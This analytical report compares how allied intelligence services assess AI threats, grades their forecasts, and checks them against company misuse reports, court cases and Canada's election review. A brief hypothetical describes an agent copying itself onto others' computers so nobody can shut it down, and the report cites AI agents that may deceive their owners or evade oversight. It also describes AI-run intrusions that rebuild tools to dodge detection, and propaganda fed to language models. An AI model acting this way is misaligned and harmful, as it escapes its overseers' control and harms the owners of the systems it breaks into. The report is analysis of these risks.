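The Norwegian services write little about AI as something great powers compete for. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's chapter on a "global technology and arms race" covers nuclear weapons, missiles, satellites and the civilian technology that goes into weapons, and it mentions AI as a means of making biological weapons. The service lists maritime, communications and navigation technology as what Russia wants from Norwegian companies. This probably reflects what Norwegian industry produces more than the value Russia or China places on AI.

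CSE, by contrast, writes about the competition as a participant. It says countries are racing to harness commercial innovations for economic gain and their own sovereignty, and it lists AI among the technologies behind the race. It wants to work with universities and companies on AI solutions made in Canada. Unlike the Dutch joint analysis, which compared American and Chinese investment, CSE doesn't rank the competitors.

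All four organisations describe AI as a tool of foreign states, and the evidence is best for Russia. The Norwegian Intelligence Service reports fake videos that imitated news organisations and state leaders during European elections, and cloned voices of experts and academics. It also reports attempts to feed manipulated information to Western language models so that their answers would suit Russia. The Brandenburg interior ministry had already reported this tactic, citing outside studies. The Norwegian service does not say whether any model's answers changed. It also does not say who detected the attempts, so it is unclear whether its account independently confirms the ministry's.

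The evidence on China is more mixed. The Cyber Centre cites Taiwanese researchers who found a likely network of more than 14,000 automated accounts around Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, some with AI-generated profile pictures. It also judges that China likely can and wants to use machine learning to build detailed profiles of voters, politicians and journalists from the data it collects. PST attributes China's growing strength in cyberspace to commercial contractors doing more of the work, and does not mention AI in its section on China.

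None of these documents contains a forecast that mentions AI agents by name. PST comes closest in saying that AI reduces the need for human operators. The Cyber Centre describes automated accounts that post links and interact with real users, a much simpler kind of autonomy. CSE lists autonomous systems among the technologies that are changing war, but gives no example of one acting independently. Most of the drones in *Focus 2026* either follow a pre-programmed route or are steered by an operator wearing goggles.

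### Scoring one forecast

The Cyber Centre's central forecast is a good one to test, because it has a percentage and its horizon has passed. The easiest version to check is that at least one of the three states would use AI to try to interfere in the 2025 election. For a hit, the public record would have to show four things:

1. Someone ran a covert operation aimed at Canadian voters, candidates or parties.
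2. It took place after 27 January 2025, when the Centre stopped taking in information, and no later than election day.
3. The operation used AI, according to the platform that hosted it or to investigators who explain how they know.
4. A government, a court or a credible investigator traced it to China, Russia or Iran.

The Centre forecast an attempt, so even a failed operation would fulfil the forecast. A deepfake made for American voters would not count just because Canadians also saw it.

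The second condition keeps a forecaster from getting credit for something already known, so it helps when a service prints its cut-off date. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) gives 2 December 2025 as its cut-off.

CSE and CSIS have not published enough to establish whether foreign actors used AI to try to influence the election. CSE reports that it supported the public attribution of two social media operations that foreign states directed to influence public opinion. It does not say that either operation used AI or that both concerned the election, and its reporting year began only on 1 April 2025. CSIS links Russian proxies to AI, but in a passage about the war in Ukraine. An outside review of the election or the platforms' own records could provide the missing evidence.

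Showing that the forecast was wrong would be even harder, because an unnoticed operation leaves the same public record as one that never happened. Attribution is a further obstacle, since the Centre could not credibly attribute 49 per cent of the AI activity it counted worldwide. If the chance of an attempt was 82 per cent, the middle of "very likely", and investigators noticed every attempt but could trace only 51 per cent of them, the chance of public confirmation was about 42 per cent, so even a well-judged forecast would probably stay unconfirmed.

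If it becomes possible to tell whether the forecast came true, the Brier score is a simple way to grade it. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if what was forecast happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Score after a hit | Score after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the Cyber Centre's "very likely" | 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
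| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of elections targeted in 2023 and 2024 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Because the Centre departed so far from the average, a hit would count in its favour and a miss would count heavily against it. But one result is weak evidence of its judgement, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong about 18 times in 100 when giving events an 82 per cent chance. A better test would take, for example, twenty separate forecasts that the Centre called "very likely" and check whether about 15 to 18 came true. It would also have to count the undecided forecasts, because hits are easier to prove than misses, and a tally of settled cases alone would make the Centre look more accurate than it is.

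PST saw an "even chance" that Islamist extremists would attempt a terrorist attack in Norway in 2026, and the same for right-wing extremists. If "even chance" means 50 per cent, neither forecast can be graded as right or wrong on its own, because each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not an attack is attempted.

PST's forecast about AI in cyber operations has a different problem, which is that PST does not define "key role". Using a chatbot to translate one email would hardly qualify and letting an AI program run most of a break-in surely would, but many real cases will fall between the two. PST could make the forecast testable by predicting that, by a given date, Norwegian authorities will publicly attribute at least one break-in to a state and find that AI carried out a specified part of it.

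The Cyber Centre's two-year forecasts run until early 2027, a period that includes the suspected AI-enabled intrusion Ottawa disclosed in November 2026. The intrusion would fulfil the malware forecast only if it used AI-improved malware against the targets the Centre named, which were voters, politicians, public figures and electoral institutions.

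## Whether any service treats AI systems themselves as a threat

Almost everything the allied services publish about AI treats it as a tool that people or states use to do harm. The clearest exception is a passage in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), the annual threat speech that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave in London on 16 October 2025. He said that MI5, which normally looks for spies and terrorists, also had to look ahead to loss of control, meaning the risks that could come from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

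### What McCallum said in October 2025

McCallum discussed AI near the end, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and introduced it as one last risk he could not ignore. He began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists already try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, and that states use it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He gave no example of either kind of misuse. He also described how MI5 uses AI, for instance to find the one picture among many that shows a gun, or a phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot.

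He spent fewer than thirty words on misuse and about 150 on autonomous systems. Other services that mention both subjects do the reverse.

His claim about those systems was modest. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm and that the time to think about it was now, but he gave no probability or date and did not say what kind of system he had in mind. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was on the whole an optimist about technology.

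McCallum added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm". This is an unusual remark from a security service, which usually investigates intentions. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running at all costs, and the agent copies itself onto other people's computers so that nobody can switch it off. Nobody wanted that to happen, but it harms the owners of those computers whether or not the agent "meant" it.

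Press reports differed on how much work MI5 had begun. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that British spies had started work on tackling the risk from rogue AI. McCallum himself was vaguer. He said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply" about what defending the country might require in the years ahead, and added, "We're on the case." Insurance Journal (2025) kept closer to his words, reporting that such systems could one day pose a security threat.

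He named no team, budget or result. In the same speech he announced a new centre for terrorism cases that involve adolescents or mental illness, and said where it was, so he would probably have mentioned something similar for AI if MI5 had already set it up. He also gave no figures, because there was nothing to count yet, though he did for other threats, such as a 35 per cent rise in the number of people under investigation for working with hostile states.

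### What MI5 and MI6 added in 2026

An archived copy of MI5's *News and Speeches* lists nothing about AI between the speech and 19 March 2026, only two statements on legal matters and Northern Ireland and an item about an exhibition. MI5 filed the speech under topics such as terrorism, state threats and accountability, but not technology. But most of MI5's work never appears on its website, so this shows only that MI5 had nothing about AI it wanted to announce.

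McCallum returned to the subject in his speech of 13 October 2026 and presented AI as a risk in itself, according to Al-Monitor. Constantin quoted him as saying that history has not prepared people for a smarter "actor" that is "capable of out-thinking us". In 2025 he had spoken of "systems" instead. Security services normally use "actor" for states, groups and people.

He also told his audience, Khanna reported, that he had received reports of thousands of threats in thirty years at MI5, and that neither he nor MI5 was easily alarmed. This is a reason to believe he was sincere, but a weaker reason to believe he was right, because by his own account nothing in those thirty years, or in history, resembles the danger he was describing.

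Constantin writes that the AI Threat Assessment Centre McCallum announced that day is the third of its kind at MI5, after units on terrorism and state threats. MI5 therefore now has the same kind of unit for AI as for its two main subjects. McCallum said the centre's job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

It is uncertain how much of that job will concern loss of control. Two of the centre's three partner bodies, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, deal mainly with criminals and hackers. The third, the AI Security Institute, also studies autonomous systems, but Khanna describes its cooperation with the intelligence services as an effort to stay ahead of people who want to misuse AI. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that McCallum worried that fairly unsophisticated attackers could become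 more capable if governments fail to put effective guardrails around AI.

Outside praise for the centre was also about misuse of AI. Farah Pandith of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the centre made sense because of threats such as the AI-generated newsreader in combat fatigues that Islamic State supporters created after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall. Analysts who have to assess terrorists' drones and chatbots every week could easily put off studying whether AI systems are themselves a threat, because they have no cases of it.

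Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, addressed loss of control at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. Metreweli said that "with imminent recursive self-improvement" the world needs mechanisms to keep AI's capabilities from growing beyond people's ability to oversee or control them, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. In 2025, McCallum had spoken of future risks without saying how far off they were. Metreweli went considerably further by calling recursive self-improvement "imminent", but gave no date either.

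Metreweli's speech also separates misuse of AI from loss of control more sharply than the headlines did. The "potentially catastrophic risks" she listed as ones MI6 is tracking were all forms of misuse, by rogue actors who might use AI to develop weapons or to attack infrastructure and cryptography. She described loss of control as something to prevent, and did not claim that MI6 had seen it happen.

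The speech closely matched government policy. Earlier that week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned that AI could soon operate without human control. He argued that recursive self-improvement could remove people from the process and that countries urgently needed an agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Metreweli said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek such an agreement. Burnham may have based his warning on what the intelligence services told him, or Metreweli may have been supporting a position he had already taken. In either case, outsiders should not treat the two warnings as separate findings.

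CIA director John Ratcliffe replied the same day at a conference in California. According to AFP's *Could AI escape human control?*, he talked about AI's promise for medicine and food supplies and said it was "like any technology" in that people need to direct it towards the right things. In this view the danger comes from how people use AI. The Dutch services assumed the same in 2024 when they wrote that AI is no threat in itself. The CIA, Britain's closest intelligence partner, therefore did not publicly endorse Metreweli's warning about control, although a short answer at a conference may not be its full view.

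McCallum had expected GCHQ, among other organisations, to be thinking about autonomous AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* reported that in the agency's first annual lecture, on 27 May, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, urged businesses to take cyber security far more seriously as AI changes the threats. She also said Britain and its allies had less and less time to stay ahead on technology. Both points concern competition with human adversaries.

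### The other allied services

Outside Britain, Simone Smit, head of the AIVD, came closest when she said that AI increasingly looks like it is "perhaps" a threat in its own right. The BfV, ASIO, ONI and CSIS made no comparable statement in their main public reports, speeches and Senate statements of 2026.

| Service | Closest public statement in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | AI is a risk in itself | Loss of control |
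| MI6 | AI must not outgrow human oversight | Loss of control |
| AIVD | AI is "perhaps" a threat in its own right | Unclear |
| ASD | AI agents may behave in unintended or deceptive ways | Risks to organisations that use them |
| ONI | New technologies, including AI, bring promise and risk | Not specified |
| BfV | AI will matter more in Russian influence operations | Adversary misuse |
| CSIS | Russian proxies use AI, and Canada must protect its own | Adversary misuse and theft |
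| ASIO | It is adopting AI quickly | Its own use |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) comes closer to describing loss of control than the agencies next to it in the table, since software that deceives its owner is at least partly outside the owner's control. But ASD raised deception alongside other risks in practical advice for organisations that install AI agents, and did not call it a danger to the country.

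The Dutch put the chance that loss of control will ever affect national security at "very small". The other services have not publicly discussed the risk, which does not mean they consider it negligible.

### Do their legal tasks explain the silence?

The Canadian law that defines CSIS's work has a closed list of threats, from espionage to subversion, all of which are things people do for a purpose. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would not qualify unless someone had released it deliberately or a foreign state was behind it. ASIO's seven heads of security are about as restrictive.

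Under the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act, the AIVD's first task is to investigate organisations and persons that may endanger the state through either their aims or their activities. A company that carelessly trained a dangerous system could arguably qualify because of its activities, however good its intentions. The AIVD would probably hesitate a long time before investigating a software company on that basis.

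MI5's mandate also centres on human threats. Under the Security Service Act 1989 it protects national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. Because "in particular" makes these examples rather than a complete list, McCallum could take up a new kind of danger without asking Parliament to change the law, which would be harder for his Canadian counterpart.

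The law cannot fully explain why some services don't discuss this threat. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 describes MI6's work in terms of the "actions or intentions" of people outside Britain, a narrower human focus than MI5's, yet Metreweli still spoke about AI beyond human control. The AIVD helped write a 2024 analysis that discussed the possibility, under the same law that supposedly prevents it from addressing the subject.

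A service's legal mandate mostly covers whom it may investigate and with what powers, and its director can still discuss other subjects in a speech. The mandate may affect the content of speeches indirectly, because a service recruits people and collects information for the tasks set out in its law. If following autonomous AI isn't anyone's job at CSIS, the director won't have staff to draft a passage about it.

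### Safety institutes, thin evidence and secrecy

Another possible explanation is that the matter belongs to AI safety institutes, whose technical staff can examine whether a model deceives its testers or tries to get around restrictions. A service that specialises in running informants cannot easily do this. On this view, CSIS leaves loss of control to Canada's institute, which the government launched in November 2024, just as it seems to leave technical questions about cyberattacks to CSE.

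MI5 has said the most of any service about AI systems as a threat in themselves, and it can draw on the UK's AI Security Institute. The Netherlands had no such institute in 2026, only a study of whether to create one, and the AIVD has made fewer and less definite statements. Having an institute may make it easier for a service to speak publicly, because the service's director can rely on people who have tested the models. McCallum mentioned the institute in his 2025 speech and brought its experts into his new centre a year later. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that having an institute makes a security service say less.

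Thin evidence would explain why the BfV and CSIS don't mention loss of control, since their annual reports cover the past year's cases and they may have had none. It doesn't explain why ASIO's head didn't raise the subject in a 2025 speech about the years to 2030, which mentioned AI three times. McCallum raised it in October 2025 without citing any cases.

More evidence became available in 2026, but AI companies held much of it. On the day of McCallum's second speech, OpenAI told British members of parliament that more incidents with rogue AI might come to light, according to Constantin. A security service hears about such incidents only if the company reports them or if an institute or the press finds them. ABC News quoted Metreweli as saying that MI6 is "with the labs" and has "an unusual and privileged view" of AI. If British services have better access to developers than the BfV or CSIS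 do, that access would be at least as good an explanation as the law for their willingness to speak.

The last explanation is that the other services work on loss of control in secret. Outsiders can't rule this out, and CSIS has written a good deal more about AI in classified papers than in its public reports. Services also have good reasons to withhold details. Companies may describe incidents only in confidence, and a published account of how to detect an evasive AI system could end up in the training data of later models. But McCallum's 150 words in 2025 revealed no methods or company secrets, and any other director could have made a similar statement.

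### Arguments over whether security services should take this up

The best argument in favour is that intelligence services exist to find out what AI developers abroad keep secret. A safety institute can test a model if the developer hands it over or sells access to it, but it cannot examine a system that a foreign laboratory keeps to itself, and it may never learn of an accident there. Metreweli said that a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere, and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing. Some will refuse, and a government may then have no source of information about their systems other than its intelligence services.

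Security services would also have to handle some of these cases, because an AI system that broke into computers and paid for servers with stolen money would at first look like a criminal or a foreign hacker. Investigators would need some time to discover that no person was controlling it. It would help if they had considered that possibility beforehand.

Security services have experience with a problem similar to one that researchers face when they test AI models. Counterintelligence officers who test an informant they doubt know that the informant may behave well only because of the test. It is unclear how far the comparison goes, since officers can also look into an informant's family, past and bank account, and a model has none of these.

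But MI5 is already very busy. In 2025 McCallum reported near-record numbers of terrorism investigations, and a year later, according to CNN, he said that the state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years. Analysts assigned to hypothetical AI threats can't spend that time investigating bomb plots. Commentators have already accused MI5 of preparing poorly for more familiar threats. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) compared the October 2026 speech, with its AI-enabled drones and bioweapons, to a spy film script, a comparison McCallum had tried to avoid the year before.

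A more basic objection is that preventing loss of control is mostly an engineering problem. Developers have to train systems to stay within their limits, and testers have to check whether they do. This work improves when researchers publish it and others try to replicate it. MI5's new centre writes for the government, so outside scientists may never see or correct its assessments. The "single version of the truth" that McCallum wants to give ministers would be a disadvantage if it were wrong and nobody outside could point that out.

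The public would have to take a lot on trust. In the speech where he raised autonomous AI, McCallum also acknowledged that the courts had justly criticised MI5 over the past year. He promised improvements and defended independent oversight. Judges can establish whether MI5 misled them, but they are not equipped to check a forecast about AI. The services also depend on the technology they would be judging. MI5 uses AI across its investigations, and Metreweli calls MI6 an early adopter. An agency in that position might understate faults in tools it likes, or exaggerate the danger to obtain money and powers.

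These objections are strong against putting a security service in charge of the problem, but weaker against a limited role in which an institute tests the models and the services supply information only they can get, above all about laboratories abroad. Collecting that information would fall within MI6's legal remit, because a foreign laboratory's decision to train or release a system is an action by people outside Britain. But a Chinese developer that discovered British spies in its network would probably conclude that they were after its models, not just checking its safety precautions.

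## Checking the services' claims against outside records

Readers mostly have to take security services' word for what they say about AI, but outsiders can check some of the claims against records published by AI companies, courts and election officials. A company can read what a hacker asked its model to do. A court hears both sides on whether somebody stole a secret, and election reviewers can compare a forecast with what investigators later found.

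These records are not entirely independent of the services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares some of what it learns about attackers with the authorities, and CSIS chaired the task force behind Canada's election review. When a record matches a service's claim, both may be based on the same evidence.

### Hackers as AI companies see them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. Humans often supervised rather than doing the hands-on work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

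One of the cases closely matches the MIVD's claim that Russian hackers partly automate their attacks with AI. Anthropic describes a group that resembles Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers the BfV calls APT 29. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. It used AI at every stage, and when security software recognised one of its tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the software no longer recognised it.

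Anthropic names the group, the targets and the stages of attack, all of which the MIVD left out. But Anthropic stopped this group in December 2025 at the earliest, and the MIVD was writing about 2025, so they may be describing different operations. In July 2026, Microsoft wrote about one of the group's techniques, which helps confirm that the attacks took place but not how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has those records.

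The BfV also described APT 29's activities in 2025 but did not mention AI. Perhaps the group started using AI later, or the BfV saw only the finished messages.

The evidence is weaker for the AIVD's claim that AI helps people with limited technical knowledge. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that individuals now run campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. Its main examples are criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an intruder went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

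But Anthropic also calls several of these criminals "advanced threat actors". If that is right, the cases show that AI saves experienced attackers a lot of work. To show that AI turns beginners into capable hackers, Anthropic would have to establish what these people could do before they used it.

An earlier case became public in time for the annual reports on 2025. That November, Anthropic said it had disrupted a China-linked espionage campaign in which Claude automated large parts of the hacking. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, reports that the attackers targeted government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers and breached a small number of them. Neither the AIVD nor the BfV used this obvious example when writing about AI and hacking.

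### Does AI automate a growing share of attacks?

The AIVD claimed that AI is doing more of the work within individual attacks, and the companies' reports support this. Whether a larger share of all attacks involve AI is a separate question.

The change is visible over less than a year. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. A month later, Google (2025) reported that attackers had started to experiment with new kinds of operation, and that state hackers from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to misuse AI at several stages of an attack. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains at the end of 2025. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale application". In September, Anthropic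 found that the method it had first documented the previous November had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

OpenAI's finding seems to contradict Anthropic's, but the two reports are eleven months apart and describe different companies' customers. Google has the widest view of the three because its analysts use records from both its Gemini models and Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for the victims.

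None of this evidence shows what share of attacks involve AI. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse. A company that always picks the most striking cases will report more and more automation as the models improve, even if the average hacker still only asks for help with a script.

Figures on ordinary misuse are rarer. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic data on 832 accounts. About 560 of them (67.3 per cent) used AI to write malware, but only about 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to help them move around inside a network they had already broken into. So most of these accounts used AI to help prepare attacks, which is far short of having AI run them. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of harm, because one account can be behind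 dozens of break-ins.

In the same Anthropic data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6 per cent. Canada's Cyber Centre had called it almost certain that AI phishing against democratic targets would increase. Anthropic's figure covers all phishing and only one company's models, so it can't show whether that forecast was right. It is still a reason not to assume that every malicious use of AI keeps growing.

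Mishcon de Reya also points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Capable attackers may choose models they can download and run themselves, without any company watching. The same limit applies to OpenAI's records of ChatGPT. The companies' counts are therefore probably too low, and they may miss the most careful state hackers in particular.

The companies also have a commercial interest in these reports. A story about hackers a company caught shows that the company is vigilant and its product is very capable, while a story about abuse that went unnoticed for months does neither. Anthropic writes that, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse it describes involved its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which is useful to know but also what customers would like to hear.

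Outsiders could do little to check the November 2025 report, because Anthropic published no technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same attackers. The September 2026 report is easier to check because it names the Russian group's malware.

### Copying a model by questioning it

The Dutch, German and Canadian services do not mention distillation (training a model on another model's answers) in their chapters on espionage and technology, but American agencies have made detailed accusations about it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA published an advisory on what the NSA calls "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agencies say these companies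 have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

The agencies also say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", as Associated Press (2026) reported. A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, and the difference matters when a security service is deciding whether it is looking at espionage or ruthless competition.

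When American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had done this. It also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That argument fits awkwardly with the denial, but it is a fair point about the technique, which developers also use on their own models.

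The accusation applies to DeepSeek, the AIVD's example of Chinese achievement. If the American agencies are right, some of that achievement came from American models. The agencies have not shown how much, and the large number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting model improved. The AIVD published its report in April, more than four months before the advisory.

The agencies' evidence probably comes largely from the companies that say they are the victims, since those companies have the records of who used their models and what they asked. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's abilities. American developers gain if the US government restricts their Chinese competitors, so they have a motive to describe distillation as theft.

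The allied services do not mention stolen models, and Google's evidence on attacks by states is consistent with that. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups, only frequent attempts by private companies and researchers to extract a model's abilities, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. However, Google can report only what it observed, and successful thefts are the most likely to go unnoticed.

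### Stolen AI secrets in court

A criminal trial produces much more detail than an annual report, and the defence can challenge that detail. The most informative recent case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019.

Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips in Google's data centres, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training large models. The press release does not mention model weights.

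While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a state programme that rewards experts for bringing their skills to China, and wrote that he wanted to help the country reach an international level of computing power.

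Google detected Ding's copying, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The detection doesn't seem to have been quick, since Ding could still download the files to his own computer in December 2023, nineteen months after he started copying them. He resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets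 partially overturned* reported. He wrote that nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department later imposed sanctions on his business network and that Ding is appealing.

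Ding's case supports part of what the allied services write about China. His application to the talent plan shows how the offers of money and careers that the BfV describes can work without an intelligence officer approaching anyone. But the services present such transfers mainly as the work of states, and in the only one of these cases where a court has tested the evidence on AI, prosecutors proved the theft but failed to prove the state's role in it.

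The Ding case also shows the risk of relying on press releases. Prosecutors announce a verdict as a success, and the January announcement still includes the claim that Ding stole "for the benefit of" China. Anyone who read only that announcement would get the outcome wrong. Annual reports carry a similar risk because they describe a service's suspicions at one moment, and nobody has to test them afterwards.

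In another case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives, to capture confidential talk about the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" in arguing to keep the engineer in custody (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Arguments for detention usually concern the risk that someone will flee, and this one is not an allegation that Saudi Arabia ordered the recording.

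In March 2026, American prosecutors also charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced AI technology to China in breach of export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The BfV describes this kind of trade only in general terms.

The latest Dutch, German and Canadian annual reports contain nothing this specific about AI. Germany's BfV publishes such details about spying and illegal exports once a case is in court, so it may have had no case about AI.

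### Canada's election review

Canada's Cyber Centre forecast in early 2025 that China, Russia and Iran would very likely use AI tools to try to interfere in that year's general election. The Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) has since supplied much of the evidence needed to judge this forecast. It contains an account by the panel of five senior civil servants who decide whether an incident threatens a free and fair vote, and a report by the task force that watched for threats for them.

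Before the election, the task force judged China "highly likely" to use AI-enabled tools. It later wrote that it "did not observe any significant use of generative AI by hostile state actors". The methods it saw were broadly similar to those of earlier elections, even though AI had become more sophisticated. The panel concluded that none of the incidents had a material impact on the election.

| Operation | Responsible state, according to the task force | Reach | Use of AI reported |
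|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about Mark Carney on the Chinese platform WeChat | China | One to three million views | No |
| Campaign against Joseph Tay, a candidate from Toronto | China | Varied, mostly low during the campaign | No |
| Websites that repeat Russian state media | Russia | Very few views | No |

The WeChat operation meets every condition for counting the forecast as correct except the use of AI. A popular news account, which intelligence links to a commission of the Chinese Communist Party, published the articles, and 30 smaller accounts coordinated to spread them. The task force doesn't say how the articles were written or whether software ran the accounts. The report has no section on Iran.

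This is not quite enough to show that the forecast was wrong. "Significant" leaves room for minor use, and the Centre's "AI tools" covers more than generative AI. The task force also thinks that foreign states probably hid their activity better than before because the public was paying more attention. Still, the review is some evidence against the forecast. If the forecast is counted as wrong, it did much worse than one based on how often AI turned up in other countries' elections would have done.

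The Centre forecast consequences more accurately. It predicted that the election would keep its integrity and that most foreign AI content would attract little attention, and the review's findings match both predictions.

It also suggests a simpler reason why CSIS left AI out of the election page in its own annual report, which is that the task force CSIS chaired had seen little AI to report.

AI did come up once in connection with Russia. After the panel heard about the Russian websites, Canadian officials told journalists about "grooming" of language models, the tactic of feeding propaganda to chatbots. Brandenburg's interior ministry and the Norwegian Intelligence Service also describe this tactic. The Canadian officials spoke about it in general and did not say that any chatbot had repeated material from these sites.

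The review is only partly an outside record, because CSIS and CSE, which includes the Cyber Centre, belong to the task force. The agencies that made the forecasts therefore helped write the account of what happened. *Foreign Interference* (2025), published by the Canadian advocacy group Probe International, questions the independence of both bodies and objects that there were no public warnings during the campaign. The second complaint is overstated, because although the panel made no formal announcement, officials told the press about the operations against Carney and Tay before election day.

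The agencies' admission is more believable because they had warned about AI beforehand and so had an interest in finding that it was a problem. Governments also have an interest, however, in reassuring people that an election was sound. Elections Canada, which runs the vote, also reported that no foreign interference or coordinated disinformation campaign had affected its running of the election, according to RED FM's *Elections Canada says misinformation had no impact on 45th general election* (2025). But it relied partly on the same task force, and a campaign can mislead voters without disrupting polling stations.

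The BfV's account of Germany's election, held two months before Canada's, does report AI-generated material. It agrees with the Canadian review that Russian campaigns mostly reached few people. Both accounts can be right, since Russia may have been less interested in Canada, where the most visible operation was Chinese. The Canadian review is easier to check because it gives an estimated number of views for its largest case.

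### From views to votes

Even the Canadian figures are hard to interpret, because the task force could not tell how many of the one to three million views came from Canada, and WeChat's users are mostly in China. If one view in twenty came from Canada, the articles had between 50,000 and 150,000 views there, some by people who could not vote.

With some help, a few articles from one established WeChat account probably drew more views than the 700 fake websites of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign did in about ten months. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different platforms and counting methods, but it suggests that an existing audience is more useful to a propagandist than a large supply of text. AI makes text cheaper to produce but does much less to provide an audience.

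OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covers four covert influence operations, notes that the people behind such campaigns typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. This makes the effect of AI hard to isolate even when investigators know a campaign used it. A story may spread because of the AI-written text, the accounts that shared it or people's existing interest in the subject.

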